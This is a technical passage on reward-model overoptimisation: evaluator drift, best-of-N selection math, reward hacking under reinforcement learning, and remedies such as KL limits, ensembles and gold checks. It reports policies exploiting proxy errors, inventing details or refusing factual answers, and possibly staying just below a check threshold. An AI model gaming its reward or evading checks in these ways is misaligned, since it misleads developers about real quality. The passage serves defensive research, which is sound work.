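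A frozen evaluator can keep giving the same responses the same scores while becoming less valid, because models' responses and people's standards change. Newer models may write longer answers, use more languages or cite web pages that the evaluator can't open, and its accuracy on older responses is little guide to its accuracy on these. A summary that impressed people two years ago may now seem ordinary to them. Rescoring old responses won't reveal either problem, because the scores will still match.

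### When to collect new human labels

*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of AI models on marketing ideas, advises checking AI judges periodically against human "anchors" to detect drift. With a frozen reward model, the anchors have to be new, because rescoring the same responses against the same labels gives the same agreement every time and would never reveal a problem. Frick and colleagues similarly note that they can collect new Chatbot Arena votes as AI models and preferences change. A fresh set also reduces the risk that the test data have leaked into training data.

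Some events call for new labels whatever the calendar says:

- one of the models has trained on the evaluator or on a close relative
- the prompts now cover a new domain or language
- responses differ noticeably in length or format from those in the last human check
- the team has changed the evaluator or its template
- the corrected interval includes a tie and the decision matters

Regularly scheduled checks are still useful for catching slow changes that nobody notices, but checks with few labels detect only large shifts. At 30% disagreement, a team can measure the evaluator's error in the win rate to within about 5 points using 400 labels. The team needs about 460 labels in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift in that error since the last check, and about 1,850 to detect a 5-point shift.

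For most teams, it probably makes more sense to label a few hundred randomly chosen pairs in every comparison that informs an important decision. The team can use those labels to correct that comparison's result and, over several comparisons, to track the evaluator's errors. If the errors stay about the same, the team can rely on the evaluator alone for minor decisions between checks, such as whether to test a new version with people.

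## Selecting or training responses for high scores

The tests in the earlier sections measure a reward model's errors on responses chosen without regard to their scores. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning favor high-scoring responses, so they tend to favor responses that the reward model overrates, even if its errors average out to zero.

Suppose that a score is a response's true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring response of 16 scores about 2.5 points above average, but its quality is only about 1.25 points above average. The other 1.25 points are error. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal errors, which is that the expected gain in quality equals the gain in score multiplied by

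$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

In this case, more selection always improves quality, which rises steadily but half as fast as the score. Quality can start to fall only if the errors behave differently at the top of the score range.

### Best-of-N and the top of the score range

Define a response's rank $u$ as the share of the policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, and write $Q(u)$ for the average true quality of responses at that rank. If answers are simply right or wrong, $Q(u)$ is the share that are right. A response at rank $u$ wins a best-of-N selection if the other $N-1$ responses all rank lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ responses could be the winner, so the winner's rank has density $N u^{N-1}$. The average quality of the selected response is therefore

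$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis on this formula, which it credits to earlier work. The formula depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to every score or changing the units makes no difference.

Suppose that 40% of responses are correct in the bottom 90% of scores, 80% in the next 9%, and 20% in the top 1%.

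| N | Winner from the bottom 90% | Winner from the next 9% | Winner from the top 1% | Winner correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 43% |
| 16 | 19% | 67% | 15% | 64% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 52% | 47% | 51% |
| 256 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 25% |

Drawing 16 responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest raises accuracy from 43%, the rate for a single random response, to 64%. With 256 responses, the selected response nearly always comes from the top 1% of scores, and accuracy falls well below 43%.

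We can also work out exactly where the gains stop. One more response changes the result only if it outranks the best so far. The chance that the best so far is below rank $u$ and the new response is above it is $u^N(1-u)$, so

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u).$$

In the example, $Q$ rises by 0.4 at rank 0.9 and falls by 0.6 at rank 0.99. Going from N to N + 1 responses therefore changes accuracy by $0.4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^N - 0.6 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^N$. This change is positive up to N = 19 and negative from N = 20, so accuracy is highest at N = 20, where it is 64.2%.

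Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ never has more turning points than $Q$. If quality always rises with rank, adding responses never lowers $V$. If quality rises and then falls, the best $N$ is the first at which adding one more response doesn't raise $V$.

A fault like the one in the example barely changes the results of ordinary accuracy tests. If the order within each band is random, a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one 56% of the time. If the top 1% were 80% correct, like the band below it, that figure would rise only to 57%, but accuracy at N = 256 would rise from 25% to 80%.

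### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Whether quality falls among the highest-scoring answers depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Suppose half of all answers are correct and have a quality of 1, the rest have a quality of 0, and each answer's score is its quality plus an independent error. The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is correct when the errors follow a normal distribution, a Laplace distribution (whose tails shrink exponentially), or a Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (whose tails shrink much more slowly).

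| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

An incorrect answer needs an error of 5 to score 5, and a correct one needs an error of 4. With normal errors, an error of 4 is 90 times as likely as an error of 5, so a score of 5 is strong evidence that the answer is correct. With errors from the t-distribution, it is only 2.2 times as likely. At a score of 30, the ratio under the t-distribution falls to 1.14, so the score is almost no evidence of correctness.

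Gui and colleagues prove the general pattern when quality is bounded and errors are independent of it. As N grows, the quality of the best-of-N response approaches the maximum under normal errors, levels off under Laplace errors, and falls back to that of a random response under heavy-tailed errors, such as those from the t-distribution. In the example with 3 degrees of freedom, the best N is only 11. A small share of heavy-tailed errors among mostly normal ones eventually has the same effect, because the heavy-tailed errors outnumber the normal ones at extreme scores.

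Errors may also depend on response quality. If they vary more among bad responses than among good ones, the very highest scores go mostly to bad responses, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one such simulation, the reward model had a rank accuracy of 83%, yet the average quality of the selected responses peaked at N = 32 and had fallen by 0.6 standard deviations by N = 512.

### How often selection backfires

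Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in the public benchmark by Frick and colleagues, which has 32 responses per prompt and answers that a program can check. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, giving 65 combinations. In 59 of these, the four top-scoring responses were correct at least as often as the average response. The other six were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

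| Reward model | Rank accuracy on MBPP+ | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Results show a statistically clear rise and then a fall as the number of samples grows only with Eurus. With four of the models, selecting the highest-scoring response made results worse from the second sample on. The highest-scoring incorrect programs were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to include a description of what the function does.

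All six reward models ranked the programs close to chance or worse, so their faults were not limited to the top scores. An ordinary accuracy test on code would have revealed the problem. Rank accuracy predicted the failures about as well as the researchers' own measure of the top scores did.

They also tested a cap on N, using half of the prompts to choose whether to limit N and to what value, and the other half to measure the result. Compared with always using N = 32, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points over all 65 combinations and 9.2 points in the six bad ones. A softer method, which picks at random but favours higher ranks, gained almost as much (0.68 and 9.2 points). In four of the six bad combinations the best cap is N = 1, which means no selection, so the practical advice is not to use that reward model for selecting code.

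Failures are more common in other conditions. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project to select among responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On school maths problems, accuracy fell from 79% at the best N to 72% at N = 512. On a set of varied reasoning problems, it fell from 17% to under 2%.

The larger N explains part of the difference, but the policy also matters, so an N that is safe for one policy may be unsafe for another. Both teams tested a Skywork reward model with about a billion parameters on the same school maths benchmark. Its selections got worse at large N with the Llama policy, while Gui and colleagues found no clear decline up to N = 256 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. On the programming problems, the four responses Eurus scored highest were correct 13 points more often than average when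 Llama 3 8B wrote the responses, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them.

The input format can also matter. When a reward model from the Tulu project received both the question and the answer, accuracy on competition maths did not clearly decline as N increased. When it received only the answer, formatted as a user message, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256. Replacing the question with a placeholder but keeping the usual format removed most of this decline, so the changed format is a more likely cause than the missing question.

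### Why a test at one N doesn't cover a larger N

If a fault affects only a share $\delta$ of responses, all with the very highest scores, it can change best-of-N accuracy by at most $1 - (1-\delta)^N$. Suppose that one response in 100,000 contains something that the reward model scores far too high. At N = 32, this lowers accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points, which no realistic test would detect. The limit rises to 1 point at N = 1,000 and 45 points at N = 60,000.

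Gui and colleagues prove that no finite test can guarantee that a reward model will work at a larger N than was tested. For any results up to some N, there is another reward model whose results match them as closely as you like up to that N, but which selects no better than chance once N is large enough. Testing on more prompts doesn't help, because the two reward models hardly differ at the tested values of N. The good best-of-16 results on RewardBench 2 therefore support using N = 16, but they are not evidence about N = 1,000.

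### Gold scores during optimisation

Reinforcement learning has no fixed pool of responses to rank. It can train a policy to often write responses that the original policy would almost never have written, so the argument about ranks doesn't directly apply.

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how far a policy can optimise a reward model before quality falls. A larger reward model supplied the gold scores, as described at the start. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

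$$\text{best-of-N: } d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N gain peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2$, which is a divergence of 4, or about 150 samples. The gain returns to zero at a divergence of 16, or about 24 million samples. Halving β doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to a divergence of 16.

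The team chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000 and used it to predict results up to N = 60,000, a much stronger test than fitting a curve afterwards. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model, and larger proxies gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference.

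A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher gold score, but both reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same divergence. This is some evidence that a better policy doesn't exploit a reward model faster, though the comparison covers only two sizes.

Independent normal errors can't explain a falling gold score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces responses unlike those in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping.

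### How much the comparisons can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* connects the possible gain to the number of comparisons. It assumes that the qualities of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ such responses is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about any others. If a share $p$ of all responses suits a given prompt, the policy can make an informed choice among about $2pM$ of them.

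The KL divergence sets a separate limit, because choosing the best of $N$ responses takes a divergence of roughly $\log N$. For a KL budget K, the two limits together give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. If every response suited every prompt ($p = 1$), 300,000 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 5.2σ, and raising the budget K above 13.3 would not increase it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to 5.6σ.

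This is hard to use as a rule for setting the KL budget because $p$ is unknown in practice. With $p = 0.001$, the useful budget for 300,000 comparisons drops from 13.3 to 6.4. The formula also levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves fall. The proof that a policy can get close to the limit uses the best possible estimate of quality from the comparisons, so it leaves out the mistakes a real reward model makes on unfamiliar responses.

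The researchers tested proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this score and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. After the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ for that proxy.

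The evidence for rapidly diminishing returns is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. Because the team picked the best N after seeing the gold scores, the fits test the effect of M but not the advice on K. The team also approximated a trained policy by reweighting existing samples instead of training one.

### When the gold score is also wrong

In both sets of experiments, the gold score comes from another reward model. If the proxy and gold models both overrate confident answers, optimising the proxy score also raises the gold score, and the increase counts as an improvement in the experiment.

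In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size, using the average of two Skywork reward models as the gold score. The average gold score rose and then levelled off, but by the end 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Even without exploitation, we would expect a mismatch of very roughly 29% by the shrinkage rule above, because the proxies had a correlation of about 0.71 with the gold score.

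The researchers then asked the policies about studies, laws and towns that don't exist. Policies trained against a Qwen-based proxy invented details in 97% to 100% of cases, compared with 83% to 95% before training. Policies trained against a Llama-based proxy learned to avoid answering. On ordinary factual questions, one Llama policy answered correctly 35% of the time before this training and 2% afterwards, when it usually explained how to look up the answer instead. Few of the prompts used to calculate the average gold score were of this kind, so the average did not show the problem.

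### What the remedies achieve

Wang and colleagues also compared several remedies on one policy and one proxy, both based on Qwen. Two language models judged how often the trained policy's responses beat the starting policy's on 300 prompts. In a gold check, the gold score replaces the proxy score for one training response, and a penalty lowers the reward further if the proxy score was much too high.

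| Reward in training | Responses checked | Win rate against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone | 0% | 66.6% |
| Proxy with a length penalty | 0% | 60.4% |
| Lower of two proxies' scores | 0% | 61.4% |
| Random gold checks, fine of 50 | 2% | 67.2% |
| Random gold checks, fine of 20 | 5% | 70.9% |
| Random gold checks, fine of 5 | 20% | 71.4% |
| Random gold checks, no fine | 5% | 68.0% |
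| Gold checks where two proxies disagree, fine of 20 | 8% | 73.1% |
| Gold score for every response | 100% | 75.7% |

The policy trained on the unprotected proxy still beat the starting policy two times out of three. A remedy therefore has to prevent the harm while keeping that improvement, and two of these remedies failed to do both.

#### KL limits

A penalty on KL divergence is the easiest protection to add, since it needs no new labels or models. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Wang and colleagues found that the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak with a weak penalty, and by at most 0.007 with penalties 10 and 50 times as strong.

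A KL limit restricts good changes as much as bad ones, and a small divergence isn't necessarily safe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a policy can stay close to its starting point and still exploit an error by concentrating on it. Suppose 1% of the original policy's responses contain a trick that fools the reward model. Raising that share to 50% takes a divergence of only 1.6, less than the 1.8 for best-of-16 sampling.

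#### More comparisons

Fitting the proxy to more data reduces the errors that optimisation can exploit, but each further reduction requires several times as many labels. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 responses, the share of the proxy gain with no matching gold gain was 42% for proxies fitted to 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

#### Ensembles

An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. Suppose five reward models all score response A at 3, but score response B at 8, 3, 2, 2 and 2. B has the higher average (3.4 against 3), probably because one model overrates it. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average leaves A at 3 and lowers B to about 1.1.

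Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five reward models were more robust than single models, and that ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining rather than only in fine-tuning. But ensembles did not remove errors that all their members shared, such as the overuse of lists described earlier. Summaries also became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality.

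Taking the lowest score seems to be a poor way to combine models. Eisenstein and colleagues found it inferior to their other methods, and in the table above it did worse than a single proxy and produced much longer responses. Wang and colleagues put the two proxies on a common overall scale, but that doesn't remove offsets that differ between prompts, which may have made the minimum less meaningful. Any ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring, and one that penalises disagreement will reject some good but unusual responses.

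#### Pessimistic selection

Yu and colleagues lower the scores of unusual responses without using several reward models. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary responses from the policy. Its predictions are poor for responses unlike those, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the reward model's score.

| Test | Reward model alone | Prediction error alone | Both |
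|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| Competition maths | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On school maths, the combined score at N = 512 beats the reward model alone at its best N by about two points. On the other two tests, it does worse than the reward model alone at its best N. The second network was trained only on responses to school maths problems, which may partly explain the worse results. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response did best on both of those tests, so the reward model was probably of little use there. The method's main drawback is that it can penalise an excellent response for being unusual.

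#### Fresh labels and refitting

Refitting the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's responses corrects it where the policy has started to exploit it. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that refitting adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score if each of $k$ rounds covers an equal part of the distance $d$ and the coefficients stay the same. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score in a single round peaks at $d = 4.5$ with a gain of 0.90. Four rounds over the same distance would give a gain of 2.14.

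This result is calculated rather than measured, and it is probably too optimistic. Splitting the distance into short rounds relies on the very beginning of the curve, where the formula is infinitely steep and, according to the researchers, likely wrong. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi in which overoptimisation shrank over successive rounds, but by less each time. Refitting requires a new set of labels each round, and scores from different rounds are no longer comparable, so a developer who also uses the reward model to compare AI models should keep a frozen copy for that.

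#### Periodic gold checks

Gold checks gave the best results in the table, apart from using the gold score throughout. With the average fine held constant, checking ten times as often with smaller fines raised the win rate by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare large fines make training erratic because a few heavily fined responses dominate each update.

Checking responses on which two proxies disagreed gave the highest win rate of any partial scheme. It used more checks than planned because disagreement grew during training, and it was no more efficient per check than random checking. The policy may also have learned to keep the proxies' disagreement just below the level that triggered a check, but the evidence for this was slight and could be due to chance.

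Each run produced about 307,000 responses, so checking 5% of them took more than 15,000 gold scores. A reward model can easily produce that many, but people spending two minutes on each would need over 500 hours. It is unclear whether a few hundred human checks would help at all.

### When to stop

The results support using an independent measure of quality to choose N or decide when to end training, and stopping when that measure stops improving, even if the score is still rising. A developer could do this for best-of-N as follows.

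1. Collect a few hundred prompts from the intended use, and have the policy write as many responses to each as the largest N under consideration, say 32.
2. For each prompt, find the top-scoring response among the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.
3. Whenever the winner changes, have people compare the new winner with the old one without seeing the scores. Each doubling changes the winner half the time, so this takes about 2.5 comparisons per prompt.
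4. Use half the prompts to find the point where doubling N stops giving a clear improvement, and confirm the choice on the other half.
5. Don't go above the largest N in the test, and repeat it if the policy, the reward model or the kind of prompt changes.

With 300 prompts, each half gives about 75 comparisons per doubling and a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so only large gains or losses will be clear. When the result is unclear, the smaller N is better because it takes less compute and is less exposed to scoring errors among the top-scoring responses. If a program can check the answers, it can check every response, and the formula for V(N) gives a more precise curve from the same pool.

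The equivalent in training is to save the policy at regular intervals and have people compare each version with the last one that was clearly better. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, so the last 230 steps raised the proxy score without improving the gold score. A fixed KL limit can't replace this check because the right limit varies widely. Wang and colleagues' policies ended at divergences of 112 to 261 without a large fall in gold score, while in the invented best-of-N example above, the score peaked at a divergence of 4.

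The final version needs a retest on new prompts because it was chosen for its results. It also needs separate tests for failures that an average score can hide. A few dozen factual questions, including some about things that don't exist, would probably have exposed the policies that learned to invent details or to stop answering.
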